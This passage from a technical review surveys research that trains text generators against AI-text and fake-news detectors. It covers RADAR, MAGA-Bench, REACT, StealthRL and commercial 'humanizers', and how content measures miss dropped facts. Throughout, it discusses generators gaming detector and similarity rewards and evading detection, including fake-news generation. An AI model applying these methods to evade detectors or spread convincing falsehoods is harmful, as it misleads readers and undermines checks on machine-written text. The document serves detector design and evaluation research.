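The detectors' scores are ROC-AUC values. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen true story as more plausible than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows GPT-4o's results for the fakes from the first and last rounds, with different sources of evidence.

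| Evidence available to GPT-4o | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 48.8% |
| Collection of news articles | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Google search results | 93.1% | 86.1% |

The detector that supplied the feedback (middle row) had the largest fall, 17.5 points. Four other models with the same news collection fell by about 11.7 to 13.8 points, which suggests that the generator hadn't just found a quirk of GPT-4o.

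Accurate articles labeled "fake" can't explain much of this. Chen and colleagues removed the failures they found, and the failure rate was about the same in the first round as in the last. Even if 7% of the fakes were accurate and the detector could only guess at those, an ROC-AUC of 82.4% would drop only to about 80%.

The last column is further evidence that the falsehoods survived. GPT-4o couldn't separate the final fakes from real news without outside evidence, but it did so fairly well when given Google results, which would not have helped if the fakes had become true. People with access to Google did better still and were right 99% of the time on 100 shuffled, unlabeled items from the last round.

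Tian and colleagues report larger effects that are harder to interpret. After one round of rewriting, five detectors' F1 scores on fake articles fell, in relative terms, by an average of 53% on the Chinese posts and 34% on the English gossip. People's F1 on fake gossip fell from 0.615 to 0.214. Scores could have dropped because the lies became more convincing or because the claims were softened until they were no longer clearly false.

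Their improved detector caught 21.7% of the rewritten fakes in the Chinese posts, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% in the gossip, up from 44.9%. This result has a similar problem, because the test contained only fake articles. A detector that had become more likely to label any article as fake, including real ones, would show the same gain.

Ma and colleagues ran a stronger test, because they evaluated their detector on Chen and colleagues' dataset, whose labels people had checked. When the generator and the detector both had related news articles, ROC-AUC rose from 72.3% to 87.0% over six rounds. When neither had them, it rose only from 70.2% to 72.0%. A detector trained mostly on accurate articles labelled "fake" would be unlikely to improve by nearly 15 points on correctly labelled articles, so label errors probably didn't dominate the training data. A smaller share of errors, perhaps 10% or 20%,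 could still be limiting the detector. Comparing a hundred of the successful rewrites with their originals would give a reasonable estimate of that share.

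## Experiments that update the detector or add an outside checker

A generator that has found a weakness in a detector can keep exploiting it until the detector changes. In SeqGAN, the rewards became misleading when the discriminator fell behind the generator. Some researchers therefore keep a simple detector reward but retrain the detector on the generator's newest texts, or have a different detector do the scoring.

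### Co-training a paraphraser with its detector

RADAR (Hu et al., 2023) trains a detector and a paraphraser together, and the paraphraser's only reward is the detector's score for its paraphrase. The detector doesn't receive the original text, so it can't compare the two. If the original says a bridge will close for six weeks, nothing in the reward measures whether the paraphrase says so too.

The rest of the training objective doesn't supply one either. It limits how far a single update can change the paraphraser's probabilities, but many small updates can add up to a large change, and the published objective has no KL penalty. Its entropy bonus encourages varied output, which works against the mode collapse of the early text GANs, but differently worded paraphrases could still all leave out the six weeks.

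Hu and colleagues continue training until the detector stops improving on a validation set. They keep the best detector and the paraphraser from the same point in training. The validation set contains human texts and unparaphrased machine texts, so they could still keep a paraphraser that had begun to drop facts.

This worked well as a way to train detectors. Hu and colleagues tested the detector on texts paraphrased by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used in the training. The detector's average ROC-AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.651 for the best existing method. On texts without paraphrasing, it scored 0.856, below the best existing method's 0.904.

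They also checked the quality of the paraphrases after training. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the output of four trained paraphrasers with that of their starting model on 100 documents, and its ratings favoured the trained ones. On pairs of similar questions from the website Quora, Hu and colleagues used a score called iBLEU, which in their version is

> 0.8 × overlap with a reference paraphrase − 0.2 × overlap with the original

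The second term penalises copying. All the trained paraphrasers beat the starting model on this score too, so training against a detector doesn't have to ruin a paraphraser, even without a content term.

This is weaker evidence that the paraphrases kept the original facts. The starting model was a general pretrained model, which is probably easy to beat at paraphrasing. A Quora question is also much shorter than the training passages, so it has fewer details to lose. Neither test measures how many of the original's facts the paraphrase keeps.

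One of the paper's examples shows why such a count would be useful. In a human-written story, an alien reports on a visit to Earth. A language model continued the story's opening, and GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the continuation. The paraphrase is about a visit to Mars. Either step could have introduced this change, and finding out which one did would require comparing the paraphrase with the continuation, which the paper doesn't print.

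### When the detector wins too easily

Co-training can also fail in the opposite way, with the generator hardly changing. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *MAGA-Bench* while building a large collection of machine-written texts for training and testing detectors. Twelve language models wrote the texts from titles, such as those of news articles or product reviews.

They first trained a detector for one full pass through the data and used it to reward the generators. The detector was correct on 99.8% of its training texts and 99.4% of new texts of the same kind. It gave almost 92% of the machine-written training texts a probability above 0.999 of being machine-written. The reward was 1 minus that probability, so nearly every text received a reward close to zero. In tests on four kinds of text, training with this reward changed ROC-AUC by less than 0.7 points.

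Song and colleagues call the problem reward overfitting. The detector did just as well on new texts from the same models and subjects, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense, but it did much worse on four outside datasets, with an average ROC-AUC of 82.9%. They argue that when the prompts, subjects and models stay the same, a detector can rely on incidental features such as length. Those features separate the two classes almost perfectly but have little to do with how human a text sounds.

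Tiny rewards don't fully explain why the generators failed to learn. They were trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so rewards of 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 should produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. But programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which can shrink the advantages considerably when rewards are this small. The differences between rewards may also have been mostly noise. Song and colleagues report the detector's scores but not the advantages, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

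The training schedule probably contributed as well. Hu and colleagues train the paraphraser and detector alternately in short steps, which gives the detector less chance to become much stronger than the paraphraser. When Song and colleagues applied that framework to their own data, the generated texts became harder to detect. Their result is therefore evidence against training a detector to near-perfection before using it as a reward, but not against co-training in general.

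### Rewards from another group's detector

Song and colleagues' solution was to divide the generators and the kinds of text into two groups. Group A wrote encyclopedia entries, how-to guides, news and scientific abstracts. Group B wrote forum posts, reviews and answers to questions. Each group had its own detector, trained on that group's machine-written texts and on human texts of the same kinds. The detectors then scored the other group's generators:

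> reward for a text x from group A = 1 − D_B(x)
>
> reward for a text x from group B = 1 − D_A(x)

D_A(x) and D_B(x) are the two detectors' estimates of the probability that a machine wrote x. A news item about the bridge belongs to group A, so its reward depends on a detector trained on forum posts, reviews and answers. That detector can't rely on the typical length of a machine-written news item, because it was never trained on one. It has to use whatever distinguishes human from machine writing across different kinds of text. Consistent with this, the method helped more when the two kinds of text were more different.

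Both detectors were retrained in every round. In a version that divided only the models, the benefit levelled off after three rounds, and a fourth made the results worse. Retraining the detectors evidently doesn't make it safe to train indefinitely.

Song and colleagues measured the effect by running twelve existing detectors on the generated texts, where a lower ROC-AUC means the texts are harder to detect. They also trained a new detector on the texts and tested it on the four outside datasets, where a higher ROC-AUC means the texts made better training data.

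| How the texts were produced | Existing detectors on the texts | New detector on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 71.4% | 82.9% |
| RADAR (2023) framework | 66.2% | 76.9% |
| RADAR (2023) framework with cross-group rewards | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| Song and colleagues' training with cross-group rewards | 67.9% | 85.0% |
| Models revising their own text, no training | 66.3% | 85.8% |

Cross-group rewards made the texts 3.5 points harder to detect and improved the new detector by 2.1 points. The first figure may understate the effect on the models that were trained, because the average also includes texts from commercial models, which made up about half of the twelve and can't be trained with this method.

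The RADAR results show why it can be misleading to judge a generator by how well it fools detectors. RADAR's texts were harder to detect than those from Song and colleagues' own training, but the detector trained on RADAR's texts was 8 points worse on outside data, and worse even than one trained on ordinary machine-written text. Cross-group rewards recovered only 2.5 of the 6 points lost.

Song and colleagues attribute the loss to RADAR's focus on paraphrases, since Hu and colleagues also reported slightly weaker detection of text without paraphrasing. Lost content could be another cause, because texts that stray from their titles would be less like the texts a detector is applied to elsewhere. Song and colleagues don't report a content measure for the RADAR texts, so this second explanation is a guess.

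A much simpler method, in which the models criticised and revised their own first drafts, produced texts that were harder to detect and slightly better as training data than those from cross-group adversarial training. It took 108 hours of computing, compared with 558 for cross-group training. Song and colleagues got their best results, 63.3% and 87.5%, by combining both methods with two kinds of changed prompt. In a smaller experiment, leaving adversarial training out of that combination lowered the new detector's score by only 0.4 points.

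### What changed in the texts

The cross-group reward has no content term. Each detector receives the finished text without its title, so an article on the wrong subject could earn a high reward if it sounded human.

Song and colleagues compared the generated texts with human texts that had the same titles. Cross-group training raised BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, from 0.825 to 0.828, and lowered the overlap in two-word phrases from 0.048 to 0.043. The texts probably didn't drift far from their subjects on average. But two people writing from the same title will choose different facts, and an overlap below 5% is too low to show whether training preserved a particular fact.

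The training didn't cause mode collapse. The number of different two-word phrases in the collection rose from 4.3 million to 5.5 million, while the human texts contained 3.3 million. The detector reward made the texts less like human writing in this respect, and Song and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

Language models often begin with an introductory remark or repeat the title, even when the prompt forbids it, and these openings are useful to detectors. Song and colleagues found that cross-group training reduced them where instructions had failed, which improved the text. A judge that receives only the text lacks the information needed to distinguish a dispensable introductory remark from a required detail such as "six weeks", so whether training keeps either one depends on how it affects the score.

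### Updating the feedback but not the generator

*Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) presents REACT, a system that updates the detector but leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It is meant for situations with only 32 to 256 labelled examples. A language model rewrites each training text to sound more human, and the detector then learns to recognise the rewrites.

The generator adapts through the examples in its prompt. A second, smaller detector, which learns to imitate the main detector's outputs, selects these examples from a pool of training texts and earlier rewrites. It picks the most human-like texts for the generator to imitate and the most machine-like texts for it to avoid. Because both detectors keep learning, the examples change during training.

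This arrangement limits content drift in two ways. The generator can't permanently learn to omit facts, because its weights never change. It also rewrites the original training text each time, rather than its own previous version, so losses can't build up across rewrites as they did in the translation chains. The generator could still copy content from the examples into its rewrite, or omit content because an example was vague. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve the meaning and the facts, but no training score depends on whether the generator does so.

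Lost content could matter more here than in the 2023 RADAR, because Duan and colleagues also rewrite human texts and train the detector to represent each one very differently from its rewrite. The detector has to separate the two by style when both report the same thing, such as a six-week closure. If the rewrite leaves out the closure, however, the detector could separate them by subject, which is easier but doesn't help it recognise machine writing. Duan and colleagues don't test whether this happens.

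REACT's F1 averaged 93.7 over four datasets, four training sizes and three random samples. The next best detector averaged 88.8, and a RADAR detector trained on the same small samples averaged 87.8. Four kinds of attack made REACT miss 10.0% of the machine-written texts it had previously caught. Because RADAR was designed for large datasets, the comparison is stronger evidence of how the detectors perform with scarce data than of which co-training method is better. With only 32 examples, RADAR's accuracy on one dataset varied by 16 points between samples, compared with 1.6 for REACT.

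Another comparison by Duan and colleagues is harder to trust. They trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, where REACT averaged 86.6% accuracy and RADAR 35.4%. RADAR's accuracy was the same for all four training sizes, with no variation between samples, which separately trained detectors would be unlikely to produce. Duan and colleagues say that RADAR gave nearly constant answers. In the same test, another detector scored 50% accuracy with an F1 of 67, which is what labelling everything "machine-written" would produce if the two classes were equal in size. But if they were equal, any constant answer would be right about half the time, not 35%. RADAR's figure may reflect a mistake in the set-up.

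The most useful result for designers comes from an ablation. Duan and colleagues replaced the chosen examples with a plain request for a human-sounding rewrite, and the average success rate of the attacks rose from 10.0% to 23.5%. On RAID, the hardest of the four datasets, they also had figures for a detector with no adversarial training:

| Training on RAID | Attack success, 128 examples | Attack success, 256 examples |
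|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 45.4% | 28.5% |
| Rewrites from a plain request | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| Rewrites guided by chosen examples | 17.0% | 20.1% |

Training on the plain rewrites left the detector easier to fool than training on no rewrites. So adding correctly labeled machine-written examples can make a detector worse. The ablation doesn't show why, but the plain rewrites may have been too easy, too similar to each other, or less faithful to their sources. Counting the facts retained in both sets would have tested the last explanation.

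### Why a fresh detector can't notice a missing fact

Retraining a detector removes some shortcuts. Suppose the bridge generator learns to begin news items with a quotation because an old detector overrates items that do. The next detector trains on many such items labelled "machine-written", so it scores them lower and the shortcut stops working. A detector from another group may never have had this weakness.

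Missing content is different because retraining the detector may bring back details without making them correct. If the generator's items become vague while journalists' items stay specific, a retrained detector can learn that vagueness is a sign of machine writing. Training would then reward the generator for including details again, but any plausible details would do. If the instruction says a bridge will close for six weeks, an item that says "two months" is just as specific, and a detector that doesn't receive the instruction can't check which figure matches it.

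With fake news, a better detector can make the problem worse. In the earlier worked example, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 led to an omission rate of 20.7% at a β of 0.5. Suppose a better detector gives the false article 0.05 and the accurate one 0.95. The reward for dropping the false claim grows from 0.8 to 0.9, and the omission rate rises to 24.2%. Swapping detectors between groups doesn't help either, because any detector that can recognise the false claim will give a higher score to the article without it.

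Only a judge that receives the instruction, such as a reward gate, can notice that the planted claim is missing. A designer could combine a gate with Song and colleagues' reward:

> reward = gate(instruction, article) × (1 − D_B(article))

The detector from the other group makes it harder for the generator to exploit the quirks of one kind of text, and the gate guards against changes to the content. None of the three systems described here includes such a gate, so we can't tell from their results how well the two work together.

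### How much a second checker would help

In the earlier example, a gate that always passed the same tenth of omissions let the omission rate reach 94%. One response is to add an outside checker built on a different model and require every article to pass both the gate and the checker.

If the second checker also always passes a tenth of omissions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only one omission in a hundred passes both. With the same invented rewards and a β of 0.1, the formula gives an omission rate of 61%. A third independent checker would reduce it to 15%. These figures assume that the checkers never reject an article with the planted claim.

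So if training continues to the optimum, a second checker that cuts the number of loopholes by 90% still leaves most of the articles without the claim. A real training run could turn out much better, because the loopholes shared by both checkers make up only 0.05% of the reference model's articles, and the generator may never write one for the reward to reinforce. It could also turn out worse, because two checkers built on similar models are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

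Running several checkers also takes a lot of compute when an article must include many facts. Instead, one model, the critic, can pick the single requirement that the article is most likely to have missed. A separate checker then looks up that requirement in the instruction and decides whether the article meets it, so an article with ten required facts needs one comparison instead of ten. The critic can't block a good article by wrongly flagging a requirement as missed, because the checker makes the final decision.

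This doesn't protect against a critic that names the wrong fact. If the article gives the right date but omits "six weeks", and the critic names the date, the article passes. A critic that repeatedly misses durations would introduce a systematic error that training exploits. The critic therefore has to be trained continually on the generator's latest articles, as a detector is in co-training.

Updating a critic or a content checker requires correct labels, which the generator's instruction can't supply. Someone has to read a sample of the articles that passed, preferably including those with the highest rewards, and compare them with their instructions. If the reader finds that the checker keeps passing "the bridge will close for repairs", they can add that sentence to the checker's next training set with the label "duration missing".

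## Whether content measures notice a missing fact

Reward gates, similarity scores and training constraints all depend on a measure of whether a text still contains what it should. If the measure barely changes when the seed fact disappears, the remedy can do little to preserve it. Most of the common measures rate how much of a text's content survived overall, but a designer needs to know whether one particular fact survived.

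### Nine facts out of ten

Suppose a fake-news generator receives a brief with ten facts about the Harbour Bridge. Nine are background, such as the start on Monday and the cost of the repairs. The tenth is the planted claim that the bridge will close for six months. The generator writes an article that includes the nine background facts but not how long the closure will last.

Atomic-fact recall is a common way to score such an article. A language model splits the brief into short claims, called atomic facts, and checks whether the article contains each one. The article contains nine of the ten, so its recall is 90%. Its precision, the share of its own claims that the brief supports, is 100%, which gives an F1 score of about 95%. But the missing fact is the planted claim, so the article is useless as a fake. An article that kept the planted claim and left out the cost of the repairs would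 get the same scores and would still work as a fake.

Averaging recall across articles makes the loss of a particular fact even harder to detect. If each of 100 articles loses one of its ten facts, the average recall is 90% whether all of them lose the planted claim or none of them does.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, found a similar gap between error rates per fact and per document. They tested four versions of an open model that rewrites machine-written text to sound human, using 90 passages based on US government publications. Every version kept at least 96% of the numbers, names and quotations checked. But 12% to 19% of the passages had lost or changed at least one of these details, because each passage contained several.

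### Similarity between whole texts

Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for two texts. Each list has to represent a text's subject, style, wording and every fact, so changing one fact may hardly alter it.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested this on 8,327 short texts. For each one, a language model wrote a near-copy with one altered fact and a faithful rewrite in different words. One near-copy changed the magnesium surface in a physics abstract to a beryllium surface. In 99.6% of cases, a small embedding model rated the near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was.

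The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals on average, which explains part of this result. But among the quarter of rewrites that grew least, the near-copies still scored 0.12 higher on average. Even after Adeola trained the model to score the faithful rewrites higher, it ranked only 29% of the cases correctly. A larger embedding model might do better.

BERTScore gives each word a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, pairs the word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. The average over the original's words is the recall, and the average over the new text's words is the precision. Researchers usually report the F1.

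This makes BERTScore more sensitive to a local change, but the effect shrinks as the text gets longer. In a 200-word original, completely losing the matches for the two words "six months" lowers recall by only about 0.01.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared the two kinds of score on 143 single sentences. They paraphrased each sentence faithfully, then changed its meaning with one edit, such as swapping the winner and loser of a match. *Sentence Smith* (2025) made similar edits and counted how often an embedding model rated the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was.

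| Study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adeola | One fact altered in a short text | Cosine similarity 0.992, compared with 0.827 for a faithful rewrite |
| Wang, Shen and colleagues | All 143 edits | Cosine similarity fell by 3.9%, BERTScore by 8.9% |
| Wang, Shen and colleagues | Roles swapped (15 edits) | Cosine similarity fell by 0.5%, BERTScore by 6.1% |
| *Sentence Smith* | Word replaced by its opposite | Altered sentence at least as close in 31% of cases |
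| *Sentence Smith* | Statement negated | Altered sentence at least as close in 29% |
| *Sentence Smith* | Roles swapped | Altered sentence at least as close in 21% |
| *Sentence Smith* | Sentence made less specific | Altered sentence at least as close in 10% |

The last row comes closest to testing for a missing fact, and the embedding models handled it fairly well. But a missing detail makes up much more of a single sentence than of an article, so the failure rate for articles could be much higher.

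BERTScore fell more than cosine similarity did, but the drop may still be too small to reveal a change in meaning. Wang, Shen and colleagues give five examples in which they changed only who did what, or which group a treatment helped. The altered sentences still had BERTScores between 0.917 and 0.934. In the same paper, ordinary paraphrases of longer texts averaged 0.854, so a cut-off low enough to accept those paraphrases would also accept all five altered sentences. The researchers' system, DEPO, uses average BERTScore as a training constraint, and they concede that the score isn't a complete test of equivalent meaning.

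### Checking one fact directly

The simplest alternative is string matching, in which a program searches the article for "six months" and ignores everything else. A long article therefore can't dilute the result.

But it also doesn't check what the words refer to. "Engineers spent six months planning the closure" would pass, while "the bridge will be shut for half a year" would fail. The program that Wang, Zhu and Chen wrote is more flexible, since it treats $1.9 billion and 1,900 million as the same amount. It still made both kinds of mistake. One original advised readers to rest for two to three days before an event, and the rewrite told them to take it easy the day before. The program counted the "2" as retained because the rewrite mentioned "a second ride" elsewhere. In another text, it counted the change from "two decades" to "twenty years" as an alteration.

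Entailment models take the meaning into account. Such a model receives two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second. To check the planted claim, a designer asks whether the article implies the sentence "The Harbour Bridge will close for six months". Adeola describes the relationship in terms of the facts F that each text expresses. Text T₁ entails text T₂ when

> F(T₂) ⊆ F(T₁)

Every fact in T₂ must also be in T₁, which may contain other facts. Here T₁ is the article and T₂ is the planted claim, so extra background in the article doesn't affect the result. The reverse test would fail for almost every article, because one sentence about the closure doesn't imply the rest of the article.

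Many existing measures were designed to catch hallucinations, so they check a text against its source and miss omissions. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes SummaC, which takes each sentence of a summary, finds the part of the source that best supports it, and averages the results. A summary that leaves out the length of the closure can still get a perfect score, because SummaC checks only the sentences the summary contains.

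Question answering has the same problem. In a typical system, one model writes questions about the summary and another answers them from the source article. If the summary doesn't mention how long the closure lasts, nothing prompts the first model to write a question about it. A designer has to write the question from the instruction instead ("How long will the bridge close?") and have a model answer it from the article alone. The model also needs the option of replying that the answer isn't in the article, or it may guess.

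Entailment and question answering, when used in the right direction, are probably the best automatic checks. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, *TRUE*, a 2022 comparison on 11 human-labelled datasets, found that these two methods performed best, well ahead of BERTScore. The two also complemented each other, which is a reason to use both.

A general measure of factual accuracy can work as intended and still be wrong for this task. Gharsallah and colleagues started with reference answers and had a language model produce five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many errors. In an answer about US Independence Day, the first faulty version changed only the date, from 4 July to 5 August. Later versions also changed the year and the holiday's official status, and the last had the country gain independence from Spain. A method that split answers into separate claims tracked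 the increase in errors better than a language model that gave only a verdict.

A measure that ranks the five versions perfectly will still put the one with the wrong date second, even if that date is the seed fact and the version has therefore failed completely.

Checks also raise false alarms. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrote summaries without changing their meaning, and the scores of all six measures it tested shifted to some degree. Some rewrites replaced a statement with an equivalent negative one, much as "the bridge will stay closed until October" might become "the bridge will not open before October". If a reward gate rejects such wordings, the generator may learn to state the planted claim in one stock phrase. The articles would then keep the claim but give the detector less varied training examples.

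### What happens when training rewards the measure

Because training multiplies any kind of omission that a measure consistently misses, results from untrained text are only a starting point.

In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) added a similarity score to a detector reward to keep the generator from producing empty or unrelated text. They compared the generator's output with plain paraphrases on that score (cosine similarity between embeddings from the E5 model) and on several others that were not part of the reward.

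| Measure | Part of the reward? | Plain paraphrases | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 cosine similarity | Yes | 0.974 | 0.901 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.926 | 0.868 |
| Entailment in both directions | No | 0.967 | 0.316 |
| Similarity as rated by a language model, 1 to 5 | No | 4.06 | 2.64 |

The last two rows suggest that much of the meaning was lost, although the first row alone would lead a reader to conclude that most of it survived.

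BERTScore also stayed high even though it wasn't part of the reward, so this gap doesn't seem to be explained just by the generator learning to exploit E5. Similarity scores seem to be insensitive to this kind of damage even when nobody trains against them, which fits Adeola's results. The entailment figure is also ambiguous. It is the lower of the scores for the two directions, so it falls when a text adds claims as well as when it loses them.

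Wang, Shen and colleagues trained DEPO's generator with three different minimums for average BERTScore, and each time the final average was only 0.008 to 0.011 above the minimum. Similarity fell nearly as far as the constraint allowed, so the minimum largely determines how similar the output will be.

A detector reward doesn't always increase measured drift. Zheng (2026), in *STYLESHIELD*, found higher similarity to the source text with a detector reward (0.928) than without one (0.921). The difference is small, though, and Zheng trained the version without the reward for less time. The similarity score also came from Qwen, the model family that supplied the generator's representation of the source text, so it wasn't a fully independent check.

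Zheng's human evaluation is more informative, because people evidently saw a loss of content that the cosine similarity scores hardly reflected. Four native Chinese speakers rated how well 100 rewritten texts preserved the content of their sources, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated a moderate and a stronger rewrite of each text without knowing which was which. The average rating fell from 4.08 for the moderate rewrites to 3.68 for the stronger ones. Cosine similarity, measured on a larger sample, fell only from 0.935 to 0.928.

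An average of 3.68 doesn't show which facts disappeared. Every text might have lost a minor detail, or a few might have lost their main point. Tian and colleagues' evaluators also judged whole texts. Human readers can reliably check a seed fact only if they know what it is and somebody asks them about it.

### Audits of commercial rewriting tools

Companies sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Their output is a large source of evidence about what happens to content when text is rewritten to fool a detector.

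For *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour, Emi and Spero read samples from 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. All three work at Pangram Labs, which develops a commercial detector of machine-written text. The company benefits if customers think humanizers produce poor writing, and also if they think humanizers are good enough to make a strong detector necessary.

The tools fell into three tiers by fluency and faithfulness. The best tools kept the tone and complexity of the original. The middle tier made the writing worse but kept its message, while the worst tools often distorted the meaning and added nonsense. One rewrite cited "Westwood, 2013", a source the tool had made up. Tools built on language models tended to stray further from the original than tools that only replaced words with synonyms.

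The only figures for the three tiers measure fluency. GPT-4o preferred the rewritten passage to the original in 26% of comparisons for the best tier and in under 3% for the worst. Masrour and colleagues read several samples per tool and didn't count lost facts, so their audit shows what kinds of damage occur but not how often.

Wang, Zhu and Chen counted changed and missing details in the output of 11 commercial humanizers from a public leaderboard, which scores the tools on evasion and embedding similarity. Of the 33 original texts, 20 contained a number, name or quotation that their program could check. Each tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of those texts.

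Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, often sample phrases that a rewrite could change without becoming false. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. The samples are small, so the highest rate, 13 texts out of 20, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 82%. The program was validated by two AI systems and no humans. The second system confirmed 26 of the 31 alterations it reviewed, so some of the reported losses are probably false alarms.

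If fooling detectors makes a tool lose content, the tools that evade detectors best should lose the most details. The correlation was in that direction (−0.46), but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08. With 11 tools and so few texts, the audit can neither establish a trade-off nor rule one out.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a detector reward had caused the losses. An auditor who has only the finished text can't tell whether the company trained its tool against a detector. Masrour and colleagues found that some humanizers are simply language models prompted to sound human. The text also doesn't show how often the underlying model dropped facts before any training, whether omissions became more common as the reward rose, or how many drafts the company's software discarded. To answer those questions, a researcher needs the original model, copies saved during training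 and the rewards for individual texts.

### A test for seed facts

A designer who has access to the generator can run a much better test, and most of the preparation belongs before training.

1. **Write the seed fact as one sentence.** For the bridge, this is "The Harbour Bridge will close for six months". Decide in advance which wordings count. "Half a year" should pass. "Could close for up to six months" should fail if the claim has to be definite, and so should an article that says six months in the headline and six weeks in the text.

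2. **Build a directional check.** Use an entailment model to test whether the article implies the sentence, and a second model to answer a question about the fact from the article alone. Try both on sets of matched articles that state the fact, paraphrase it, leave it out, negate it or change it. Record the error rate for each kind of article separately, because a low overall rate can hide one kind of omission that always passes.

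3. **Keep a separate evaluator out of training.** It should use a different model from the reward gate, and nobody should use its scores to filter the training data or to choose which saved copy of the generator to keep. Run it on the trained and untrained generators with the same prompts. If the share of articles that pass the gate rises during training while the share that pass the evaluator falls, the generator is probably exploiting the gate.

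4. **Have people check a random sample.** The readers need the seed fact and the article, but not the reward or the automatic verdict. Two people should read each article independently, and the report should give the number of failures, the number of disagreements and a 95% confidence interval.

A sample of ten articles, the number checked for each version of Hallucination Self-Play, can reveal only a drastic collapse. With no failures in 100 articles, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, and with none in 300 it could be as high as about 1.2%. Five failures in 100 give an estimate of 5%, with an interval from about 2% to 11%.

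The right sample also depends on what the designer wants to know. A random sample of everything the generator writes gives its omission rate. To estimate the share of label errors in the detector's training data, the designer needs a random sample of the articles that passed the gate. That share could be much lower or higher than the omission rate. Neither estimate should include articles chosen for their high rewards.
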